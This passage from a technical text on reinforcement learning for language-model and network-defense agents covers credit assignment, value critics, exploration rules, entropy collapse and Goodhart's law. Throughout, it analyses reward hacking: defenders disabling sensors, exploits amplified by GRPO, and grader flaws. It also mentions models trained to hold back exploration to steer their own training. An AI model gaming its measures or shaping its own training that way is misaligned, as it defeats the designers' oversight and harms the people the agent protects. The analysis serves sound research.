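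The choice of λ matters more in long episodes. At λ = 0.99 and without discounting, a final reward that arrives 1,000 steps later keeps less than 0.01 percent of its weight in the first action's advantage. Several recent methods therefore set λ = 1 − 1/(αL), where L is the length of the attempt. The final reward then keeps a weight of at least about e^(−1/α), which is 14 percent for α = 0.5 and 51 percent for α = 1.5. A smaller α reduces this weight and makes the advantage estimate depend more on the value critic.

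### GRPO compares whole attempts

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard method for training language models with rewards, uses a value critic that is usually a second copy of the model. This roughly doubles the memory needed for training. GRPO, the method behind the rubric experiments described earlier, replaces the forecast with the average score of several attempts at the same task:

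Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight attempts succeed, with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. On a security exercise that the agent solves 2 percent of the time, about 85 percent of groups of eight would contain only failures. A value critic wouldn't help much, because it would predict a score near zero and the failures would match that prediction.

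GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so the deleted log still gets as much credit as the repair. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) add that GRPO's baseline describes the start of the task and becomes less relevant as the attempt proceeds. They show the language model the successful outcome and measure the probability it then assigns to each action. Actions with a higher probability than the attempt's average get extra credit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate from 66.1 to 73.8 percent on WebShop, a simulated online store, and from 77.6 to 91.4 percent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form.

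*Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) instead compares attempts that branch from a shared earlier point, which gives separate credit to individual steps without a value critic. The method needs an environment that can restart from a saved state, which is easy for a simulated network and hard for a real one.

It is not settled why GRPO works as well as it does. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that the calculation that updates a language model already carries information about how earlier positions affect later rewards. They prove this for a simplified model with continuous actions. The result is approximate for real models, which choose discrete words, and the approximation is worse when the choices are more random.

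### What the value critic can see

Developers discard the value critic after training, so it can use information that the agent will never have. In the simulated office network, for example, the critic could read the simulator's record of compromised machines.

Venkatraman and colleagues explain that the value critic can be given a reference answer that existed before the attempt, but not the result of the attempt it is evaluating. With the result, it could predict the reward exactly, and every advantage would be zero. In their four experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, training reward was always higher when the critic had extra information than when it did not. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the critic received the completed grid and no longer had to work out the solution itself.

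Those results are for training reward. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, also tested a model on unseen problems. When they trained it on 1,460 mathematics problems and gave the value critic the answers, performance on a separate mathematics test rose faster than without them, but also peaked and declined earlier.

Qi and colleagues traced some of the instability of value critics to two ordinary implementation choices. First, rewards in their experiment were 0 or 1, but the standard design could predict values far outside that range. Restricting predictions to the range made training stable. Second, the critic's training target consisted partly of its own earlier predictions. The critic matched this target almost perfectly, but the policy's training remained unstable. They fixed this by using the final reward as the target. Checks of a value critic's accuracy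 should also compare its predictions with the final reward.

### PPO against GRPO at different batch sizes

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The runs most like security work trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to complete tasks by typing commands in an isolated computer environment. Each attempt could take up to 64 turns, and hidden tests of the environment's final state determined the reward.

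The researchers varied the batch size, the number of attempts used for each policy update. The table shows average scores in percent on two sets of unseen terminal tasks after 200 updates. The model scored 18.0 before training.

| Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, heavier reliance on the value critic (α = 0.5) | PPO, lighter reliance (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
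| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO led by up to 5.9 points with the smaller batches, but the lead disappeared with the largest. The pattern was similar on mathematics problems, where the researchers also tested a version that relied much more heavily on the value critic (α = 0.1). GRPO outperformed that version at 1,024 or more attempts per update.

Their explanation is that larger batches average out noise but can't remove a consistent error. They measure how closely an update points in the ideal direction, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation:

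expected match ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and c is the match that an unlimited batch would reach. Suppose that PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. PPO's updates are better with a batch of 100 attempts (0.57 against 0.45), but GRPO's are better with 1,600 (0.89 against 0.78). In experiments with a simulated running robot, the formula's predictions had a median error of 0.003.

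The value critic helped more on longer tasks. On Pendulum, a classic task in which the agent swings up a pole, GRPO overtook the most critic-reliant PPO at a batch size of 4 when episodes lasted 5 steps, 256 when they lasted 25, and 65,536 when they lasted 200. This suggests value critics would help network-defense agents, whose episodes also run to hundreds of steps, though the study didn't test any.

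The Pendulum results also showed a problem with GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When a group's scores are nearly identical, the division turns tiny differences into full-size updates. In 25-step episodes, the spread of scores in the most varied groups grew to hundreds of times the spread in the least varied, and GRPO did worse with the division than without it. Network defenders that accumulate fractional penalties could have the same problem.

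For the terminal agents, PPO with 128 attempts per update slightly outscored GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 hours of processor time compared with GRPO's 342. The estimate leaves out about 50 hours spent preparing the value critic, but even with those included, PPO's total was less than half of GRPO's. With 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO while using 18 to 29 percent less computation.

The results on terminal tasks come from one model and one training run per setting, so differences of a point or two mean little. The value critic also received the grading tests and the target state, which developers may not be able to supply for other tasks. In mathematics, removing such hidden information changed accuracy by at most 0.9 points, but Wei and colleagues did not repeat that check on terminal tasks.

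Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with 128 attempts per update and tested them on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Their method with a value critic solved 29.8 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for GRPO and 23.0 percent for the starting model. The method makes one attempt per task, so it doesn't have to wait for the slowest attempt in a group. The developers of the open model GLM-5.2 used it in training, but the published comparison doesn't show whether its lead would hold with a larger batch.

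### Training on the forecast alone

*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) went further and let the value critic replace the final reward in many updates. Its method, AC2, starts from part of an earlier attempt and generates 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each. Most of these stop before the attempt is finished. The critic scores the point where each one stops, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

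AC2 uses these forecasts for a problem only if the model has solved it at least once, the value critic's latest recorded error on it is below 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average recent error across problems is below 0.20. It still runs the continuations to completion for a quarter of the qualifying problems, to check the forecasts against real rewards.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems, with another language model as the grader. On 60 separate problems, AC2's best average score was 20.57 percent and GRPO's was 18.50 percent. GRPO took 120 training steps to reach its best score. AC2 passed that score after 90 steps and used 2.5 times less computation to generate text.

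Checking the forecasts separately for each problem seems to matter. In a variant without that check, the score fell from 13.56 to 13.10 percent between steps 30 and 40, while a comparable run with the check reached 15.33 percent by step 40. Shorter continuations of 2,000 tokens also did worse, with the score peaking at 16.62 percent before falling to 13.57 percent.

The 2.5-fold saving excludes the computation used to run the value critic, grade the proofs and update the model. Both peak scores are the best of many checkpoints on the same 60 problems. When the researchers counted only the best of 16 attempts per problem, the two methods leveled off at about the same score. AC2 has to revisit its training problems to measure its errors, so it doesn't suit tasks that the agent sees only once.

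These results seem to conflict with those of Wei and colleagues, who found that relying heavily on the value critic lost its advantage in large batches. AC2 relied on the critic completely for qualifying problems, with about 3,000 continuations per step. The most likely reasons for the difference are that AC2 used the critic's forecasts only where they had recently been accurate, and only after long stretches of work. Neither study tested AC2 on agents that operate a computer.

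### How a policy exploits errors in its value critic

A value critic's errors do little damage when they are the same for every option. At step 40 of AC2's training, the critic's scores were on average 0.18 too high in groups where it scored every continuation. If all 16 scores in a group are too high by the same amount, subtracting the group's average removes the error. Errors that differ between options are more dangerous, because a policy that favors the highest score also favors the largest overestimate.

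The highest of several value estimates tends to be too high, even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0, and the critic's estimate of each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 in three of the four equally likely cases and −1 in the other, so its expected value is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. With ten such actions, the expected maximum is 0.998. The MiniCAGE defender has 145 actions to choose from.

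Bootstrapping can spread the error. If training uses the highest estimate as the value of the next state, then at γ = 0.9 the preceding state's value is overestimated by 0.45, and part of that error carries back to earlier states.

An agent that overestimates an action's value usually lowers its estimate after trying the action and getting a disappointing reward, but an agent that learns only from recorded incidents can't try the action. If the operators in those records never shut down a certain server, the agent has no evidence against a forecast that shutting it down would work well.

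The correction is also missing when a finished agent uses a fixed value critic to choose its actions. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes methods that sample several actions and take the one with the highest forecast. Reinforcement learning theory shows that this improves on the original policy if the forecasts are exact. If they aren't, sampling more actions also gives the agent more chances to choose one whose forecast is too high.

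### What each remedy gives up

A double estimator uses two value critics with independent errors, one to choose the action and the other to estimate its value. If the first critic overestimates an action, the second is no more likely to overestimate it too, so the expected value in the example falls from 0.5 to the correct 0. Another common remedy scores each action with both value critics and keeps the lower estimate. The table gives the expected value of the chosen action under each method, assuming independent errors of +1 or −1 throughout.

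| Situation | True best value | One value critic | Double estimator | Smaller of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions, both worth 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Two actions, worth 1 and 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Ten actions, all worth 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.89 |

The double estimator is too low in the second row because the first value critic picks the worse action a quarter of the time. Taking the smaller of two estimates also undervalues good actions, and it does little to prevent overestimation when there are many actions, since both critics will probably overrate at least one of them. Neither remedy helps if the two critics make the same mistakes, as they may if they learn from the same data. For a language-model agent, adding a second critic may also mean training another large model.

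Conservative estimates lower the value of actions with little data. For example, a designer could subtract the estimated uncertainty from each forecast. If shutting down a server has a forecast of 8 with an uncertainty of 5, and restoring it has a forecast of 6 with an uncertainty of 1, the adjusted values are 3 and 5, and the agent restores the server. This is sensible if the 8 is a guess. But if shutting the server down is the better response to a new kind of attack, the agent will keep restoring it and won't learn that shutting it down works better.

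### Accurate forecasts of a bad measure

All these remedies bring the forecast closer to the grader's actual reward, but they can't help when the reward itself is wrong. For example, the three-point removal bonus described earlier favors a defender that lets the attacker in and removes it on alternate steps. At γ = 0.9, a perfect value critic for this defender values the clean network at about 8.9, all of it from future intrusions and removals. If the defender keeps the attacker out for one step, it earns nothing, and δ is 0.9 × 8.9 − 8.9, or about −0.9. Training then discourages the defender from protecting the network, even though the forecast contains no error.

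Wei and colleagues found a faulty measure in one of their terminal test sets. A task called neutron-submission lacked its input data, so an empty report could receive full credit. They removed the task from the test. If it had been part of training, a perfect value critic would have predicted full credit for an agent about to submit an empty report.

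## Balancing exploration and exploitation

A value critic can only learn from what the agent has tried. An agent that learns from its own experience has to divide its attempts between exploration, which is trying actions whose value is uncertain, and exploitation, which is repeating the actions that have scored best so far.

### The cost of settling too early

Suppose a defender can respond to a suspicious login by isolating the machine or by resetting the user's password. The grader gives one point if the attacker has lost access an hour later. Isolation has worked in 12 of 20 attempts and a reset in 2 of 5, so their average scores are 0.6 and 0.4. A defender that only exploits will choose isolation from now on.

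But suppose the true success rates are 0.6 for isolation and 0.8 for a reset. The chance that a reset succeeds at most twice in five attempts is then about 6 percent, and that is what happened here. The defender will never discover its mistake, because it no longer collects evidence about resets.

Regret measures what such mistakes cost:

regret = Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ))

Here μ* is the expected reward of the best action, and μ(aₜ) is the expected reward of the action chosen at step t. Each isolation adds 0.2 to the defender's regret, which reaches 200 after 1,000 alerts. A defender that tossed a coin every time would have a regret of only 100. Researchers can calculate regret in a simulator, where they know the true rates, but the agent can't.

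### Four exploration rules

The simplest rule is epsilon-greedy. With a small probability ε the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest average. At ε = 0.1, the defender would try a reset on 5 percent of alerts and eventually learn that resets work better. After that, it would still choose isolation on 5 percent of alerts, which adds 10 points of regret per 1,000 alerts for as long as ε stays the same.

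The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule directs exploration toward actions with little evidence. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of decisions so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried that action. After 25 alerts, the scores are:

- Isolation: 0.6 + √(2 × 3.22 / 20) = 0.6 + 0.57 = 1.17
- Reset: 0.4 + √(2 × 3.22 / 5) = 0.4 + 1.13 = 1.53

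The defender therefore tries a reset. If it fails, the reset's score drops to about 1.38, still the higher of the two, so the defender resets again. The bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates. In simple problems like this one, total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses probabilities instead of a bonus. The agent keeps a distribution of plausible success rates for each action, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the action with the highest draw. If the defender began by treating all success rates as equally likely, it would now pick the reset about 22 percent of the time.

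An entropy bonus suits methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of action a. For two actions, H is 0.69 when the policy chooses evenly, 0.33 when it favors one by 90 to 10, and 0 when it always makes the same choice. The designer adds βH to the training objective, where β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 0.1 and averages of 0.6 and 0.4, the best policy under the combined objective chooses a reset 12 percent of the time. The bonus doesn't depend on how often the agent has tried each action, so the policy would still choose a reset 12 percent of the time even if 10,000 trials confirmed those averages.

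| Rule | What it takes from the measure or the value critic | Chance of trying a reset next |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) | Average reward of each action | 5 percent |
| UCB | Average reward and number of tries | 100 percent |
| Thompson sampling | Record of successes and failures | 22 percent |
| Entropy bonus (β = 0.1) | Advantages that train the policy | 12 percent, once training has settled |

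In tasks with many steps, the value critic's forecasts usually replace the simple averages, so an overestimate can attract exploration until experience corrects it.

No such correction occurs when the measure is wrong. Suppose the grader awards the point if no further alert arrives within an hour, and the defender has a third option, switching off the sensor. UCB would find this option immediately because it tries every action at least once. Epsilon-greedy would pick it by chance after about 30 alerts on average. Both would then choose it most of the time, and their regret, calculated from the grader's points, would look low.

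A wrong measure can also discourage the defender from exploring a good response. If every password reset triggers a routine alert, resets will score zero even when they work. The defender will soon rarely try them, so its designers will have little data that could reveal the error.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

Random choices seldom find a reward that takes many correct steps to reach, so curiosity methods add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. In a small simulator, the bonus can be 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state, so it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. On a real network, almost no state recurs exactly, so many methods train a second model to predict what the agent will observe next and use the size of its error as the bonus. The bonus disappears as situations become familiar and the model learns to predict them.

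Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tested a prediction-error bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. An agent trained on the bonus alone consistently found more than half of the rooms. Their best agent, trained on both the bonus and the game's score, often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

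Curiosity can fail when it gives an agent a bonus for prediction errors. More exploration reduces errors caused by inexperience but not those caused by randomness. An agent watching television static keeps earning the bonus because its predictions never improve. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this "noisy television" problem by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although with enough training some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

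Burda and colleagues addressed this by having the model predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network that reads the current observation. The same observation always produces the same output, so the error should shrink with experience. But when *Beyond Surprise* (2023) let an agent carry a television through a maze, this method still gave its largest bonuses for watching the television, probably because every screen of static is a new image. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) instead estimates how much of the error is irreducible noise and discounts that part.

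Networks contain plenty of noise. Encrypted traffic looks random by design, and guest Wi-Fi brings a constant supply of unfamiliar devices. A defender that gets a curiosity bonus for unpredictable observations might keep scanning these while an intruder with a stolen password logs in at the usual hours and looks predictable. The defender may even be able to trigger the bonus itself by restarting a server, which produces a burst of new process numbers and connections. An attacker who knew about the bonus could generate noise to distract the defender.

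### An inconclusive test in the CAGE simulator

The best-documented test of curiosity in network defense comes from Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*. They trained the winning defender from the CAGE 2 competition with and without a curiosity bonus, 15 times each, for 75,000 episodes per run. Of the two scripted attackers, Bline has the network's layout in advance and heads almost straight for the operational server, while Meander has to explore. These are the average scores over 100 steps, with standard deviations in parentheses; scores closer to zero are better.

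| Attacker | Without curiosity | With curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Bline | −16.0 (5.5) | −18.1 (10.0) |
| Meander | −17.0 (4.3) | −19.0 (7.8) |

Curiosity made the average slightly worse and the results less consistent. However, the paper gives no p-value for this comparison, and it tested a much larger bonus with only one model. The result also conflicts with the earlier *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which describes an entry to the first CAGE competition. In that entry, curiosity nearly doubled the reward of the defender trained against Bline.

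Bates and colleagues suggest that their defender had already learned every strategy within its capabilities, partly because a fixed rule chose its decoys. They also suspect that curiosity helped in the first competition by finding unorthodox strategies that took advantage of simulator bugs.

### Entropy collapse in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution. Reinforcement learning often concentrates this distribution until the model gives nearly the same answer on every attempt, which researchers call entropy collapse. Identical attempts earn identical rewards, leaving GRPO no differences in reward to learn from.

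Entropy can collapse quickly. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO. Its average entropy per token started at about 0.25, roughly the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 93% and 7%. The entropy dropped sharply within the first 50 steps and soon approached zero.

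*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the entropy of a model meant to write code edits fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. The task was so hard that almost no attempt earned the pass-or-fail reward, and very short outputs avoided making things worse.

Entropy collapses because training usually reinforces choices that were already common. Suppose a model picks one repair 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent. If a success with the common repair moves the split to 95–5, entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.20. A success with the rare repair might move the split to 85–15 and raise entropy to 0.42, but the model produces that repair less often. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also found lower entropy when the training data were less varied.

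Researchers disagree about how much the loss of entropy matters. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), by Ganqu Cui and colleagues, found that after 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy had fallen by 73 percent and models had made 76 percent of their eventual gains. Cui and colleagues fitted the relationship between entropy H and performance R with

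R = −a·e^H + b

where a and b are constants. On this account, a model buys performance with entropy, and its performance can't exceed b − a, the value at H = 0.

That formula describes runs in which nobody controlled entropy. With control, performance can improve without a lasting fall in entropy. Jin and colleagues applied an entropy bonus only when entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy then fluctuated around that level, while accuracy on a mathematics competition kept improving and surpassed that of a model trained without the bonus.

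*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The methods that kept the most entropy were not consistently the most accurate. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the two models it trained solved 61 and 71 percent of a set of mathematics problems.

Total entropy includes both useful and useless variety. In all 12 trained models, entropy was higher in failed attempts than in successful ones, so part of a decline in entropy may reflect fewer errors. Losing different correct strategies is more worrying, and Yu and colleagues found some narrowing of these strategies in every trained model for which they could report it. For an agent that writes patches, losing three ways to phrase the same length check would be harmless, but losing the idea of replacing the unsafe function might not be.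 The researchers trained each model only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### Which remedies helped

*STARE* (2026) reports that raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's token probabilities as it writes, only delays the collapse. Other remedies change the training update. Standard GRPO reuses each batch of attempts for several updates and stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20 percent. A token at 50 percent can therefore reach 60 percent, but one at 1 percent can reach only 1.2 percent. Clip-Higher raises this limit to 28 percent, so the probabilities of rare tokens in successful attempts can rise further.

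Xu and colleagues' method, OPEFO, estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then rescales the updates so that the increases and decreases roughly cancel. They compared it with several alternatives on six mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives the share of 30 competition problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Method | Entropy during training | Average accuracy (%) | Solved in 32 attempts (%) |
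|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | Collapsed | 45.5 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | Collapsed | 50.1 | 61.3 |
| Fixed entropy bonus | Grew out of control after about 400 steps | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| Clip-Higher | Oscillated | 49.8 | 57.7 |
| OPEFO | Stable | 52.4 | 62.4 |

OPEFO did best, but most of its advantage over standard GRPO comes from making only one update per batch, which didn't prevent the collapse. The fixed bonus produced the most entropy and solved the fewest problems in 32 attempts. Xu and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks, so gaps of a point or two are uncertain.

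Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which limit updates on the few tokens that reduce entropy most. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a summary in a training library's documentation, reports that a 32-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 45.8 percent to 50.3 percent with Clip-Cov and 52.2 percent with KL-Cov. But in Yu and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 percent accuracy to 0.2 percent within 400 steps, as its answers grew to the length limit.

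*LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) trains the policy to spread its probability across good answers according to their advantages. In a test problem with 50 actions, including three clusters of good ones, GRPO settled on a single action, while LAD kept all three clusters. LAD also raised accuracy on mathematics and code. In the same comparison, KL-Cov helped with mathematics but lowered the score on one coding benchmark from 32.5 to 29.5 percent. Results from mathematics may therefore not carry over to code, let alone to network defense, which none of these studies tested.

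### Exploration also finds loopholes

Suppose that one in 1,000 of an agent's attempts happens to exploit a flaw in the grader. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one exploit in N attempts is

1 − 0.999^N

The chance of at least one exploit in a group of eight attempts is about 0.8 percent, so a short trial will probably show none. In 10,000 attempts, a small training run, the chance is above 99.99 percent, and the expected number of exploits is ten.

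GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success. If the exploit is the only one of eight attempts to earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the group's mean is 0.125 and its standard deviation is 0.331. The exploit's advantage is then 0.875 / 0.331 = +2.65, compared with +1 for each success in a group where half the attempts succeed. A lone success in a group of n gets an advantage of √(n − 1), so larger groups reinforce it more strongly.

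The process can then become self-reinforcing. If the updates raise the exploit rate to 1 in 100, about 8 percent of groups will contain an exploit. At 1 in 10, 57 percent will. The exploit stands out this much only if the honest attempts fail, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that gaming appeared only on hard problems. The agent also has to be likely enough to try the exploit. If it does so once in a billion attempts, there is only a 0.001 percent chance that 10,000 attempts will include one.

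Reducing exploration makes an agent less likely to find an exploit but doesn't fix the flaw in the measure. A defender that settles early on isolating machines may never try switching off the sensor, so its training score will match its ground-truth score. The same measure could still reward switching it off in a longer run, or with a more capable model that finds the option sooner. Jang, Falck and colleagues also showed in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that models can be trained to hold back exploration in ways that influence their training.

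A clean record also doesn't rule out occasional exploits. If 1,000 independent attempts contain no exploit, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a defender that handled 100,000 alerts a year would exploit the flaw about 300 times. Designers can make better use of exploration by encouraging it in a trial run, repairing the flaws the agent finds, and then discarding that agent.

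After the CAGE 2 competition, the simulator's maintainers fixed two bugs, one of which had made an attack fail on two employees' machines. Bates and colleagues retrained the winning defender on the repaired version, and its score against Bline fell from −13.8 to −16.0. Training it on the old version reproduced the original score. Less exploration might have kept a defender from benefiting from the bugs, but the simulator would still have needed repair.

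### Exploring on a live network

Random actions that are harmless in a simulator can do serious damage on a hospital network. A defender that makes one decision a minute and explores on 5 percent of them would take 72 exploratory actions a day, any of which might disconnect a server that doctors need. A real network also can't return to its earlier state after a mistake. Failing to respond can do just as much harm, and the agent learns how much only by ignoring an intrusion.

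The usual answer is to explore in a simulator. In the CAGE tests, every episode began with an attacker already inside the network, so each training run involved 75,000 intrusions, far more than any organization could learn from. CybORG, the software behind CAGE, also includes an emulator that runs on cloud servers, which its developers used to check that actions have the same effects as in the simulator. Such checks can miss errors, as the two bugs show.

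Designers can also restrict what the agent may try on the live network. They might let it scan machines and place decoys freely but isolate only one workstation at a time, and never a critical server. This limits the damage from a bad experiment, but the agent can't learn about the forbidden actions by trying them there. If isolating a critical server is the right response to a fast-moving attack, the agent has to learn that from a simulator or a person.

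Requiring human approval lets the agent try more actions, since an operator can reject the dangerous ones. But approval is slow, and operators will tend to reject whatever looks unfamiliar, so the agent mainly gains experience with responses they already trust. If the training software counts a rejection as a failed action, the agent also learns to propose what operators approve, whether or not that protects the network.

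## Deciding how far to optimise an imperfect measure

Wider exploration and longer training tend to raise an agent's score, but when the measure is imperfect, a higher score can mean a worse result. Designers who can't repair the measure can still limit how hard the agent optimises it. They can stop training early, penalise the agent for moving away from its starting behaviour, or have it choose at random among good options. Each method gives up some performance and depends on knowing something about where the measure fails.

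### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control. In the popular version of Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

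Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a team trains 100 network defenders and keeps the one with the best score over ten test episodes. The winner is probably good, but it was probably also lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, where the noise is independent of the true score, averages zero, and both follow a normal distribution:

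expected true score = average + (proxy score − average) × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If true performance and measurement error have equal variance, a defender that scores 2 points above average is, on average, truly 1 point above it. The team will be disappointed, but the top scorer is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant of Goodhart's law to beat, because statistics can correct for it.

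Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which the proxy worked. Among ordinary networks, fewer alerts usually mean fewer intrusions, but a network with no alerts at all may have most of its machines disconnected. This variant is harder to anticipate because data from the ordinary range show no sign of the change.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the outcome are correlated, but neither causes the other. For example, a large security team may both improve a company's defences and close security tickets quickly. An agent that learns to close tickets faster doesn't enlarge the team, so it may not improve the company's defences.

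Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who games the proxy on purpose, such as an attacker who knows the alert threshold and stays just below it.

A falling true score alone doesn't show which variant is responsible. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the four categories as hypotheses that need evidence of the mechanism. Different variants can need different fixes. Running more test episodes would reduce the noise in the first example but would not reconnect any machines in the second.

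### When a proxy is hackable

Suppose a network defender can follow one of three policies. The proxy rewards an absence of alerts, and the true score also counts whether people can work.

| Policy | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| A: responds only to confirmed intrusions | 5 | 5 |
| B: also isolates suspicious machines | 8 | 8 |
| C: keeps nearly every machine disconnected | 10 | 2 |

Moving from A to B raises both scores by 3, but moving from B to C raises the proxy score by 2 and lowers the true score by 6.

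Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this pattern into a definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. In the example, B and C are such a pair. If the agent could only choose between A and B, the same proxy would be unhackable.

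The paper's main theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to the set of all stationary stochastic policies, which choose actions with probabilities that depend only on the current state. If two reward functions are unhackable on this set, then either at least one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return, or the two are equivalent, meaning they put all policies in the same order, including ties. A proxy that is safe under any amount of optimisation is therefore either useless or already as good as the true reward. The paper's abstract states that one of the two functions must be constant, which leaves out the equivalent case.

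Another example shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose three policies have proxy scores of 0, 5 and 10 and true scores of 0, 8 and 10. The proxy ranks them correctly. Now add a fourth policy that, at the start of each episode, follows the best policy with probability 0.6 and the worst otherwise. It averages 6 on both measures. The proxy ranks it above the middle policy (6 against 5), but its true score is lower (6 against 8). To prevent every such misranking, the middle policy's proxy score would have to be 8, which would make the proxy identical to the true score.

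A stationary policy can't pick one of two policies at random at the start and then stick with it, so Skalse and colleagues use a more general argument. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of visits, so each reward function makes return a linear function of the visit counts. If two of these functions increase in different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. The set of all stochastic policies has room for a small change in any direction, and so does the set of policies that score close to the best on the proxy. Considering only those good policies therefore doesn't remove the conflict.

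Useful unhackable proxies can exist when the list of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that chooses which of three equally important rooms to clean. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is unhackable, but rewarding it for only one is hackable, because cleaning that room would score higher than cleaning the other two. They also claimed that every finite list containing at least two policies with different visit counts allows a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies of unequal true value, a non-trivial proxy either ranks them correctly, which makes it equivalent, or reverses them, which makes it hackable.

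Under this deliberately strict definition, a proxy is hackable even if training would never produce the two policies in question. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition to only the trained policy and a reference policy, which is closer to what a designer needs to know.

### Why the true score rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same picture of slopes to explain why optimising a proxy often helps at first. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces. If the angle between the proxy's slope and the true reward's slope is less than 90 degrees, moving straight up the proxy's slope also raises the true reward. Eventually the policy hits a face of the solid, and training can continue only along it. Moving in this new direction still raises the proxy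 but may lower the true reward.

For example, suppose two quantities describe a defender's behavior, x for intruders removed and y for machines restarted. The proxy is x + y. The true score is x − 0.5y, because restarts interrupt people's work. Training first raises x and y together, and the true score rises by 0.5 when both rise by 1. Once the defender has removed every intruder, at x = 1, only y can increase. Each further restart then raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true score by 0.5.

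Their stopping rule watches how quickly the proxy improves as the policy moves. Training stops when

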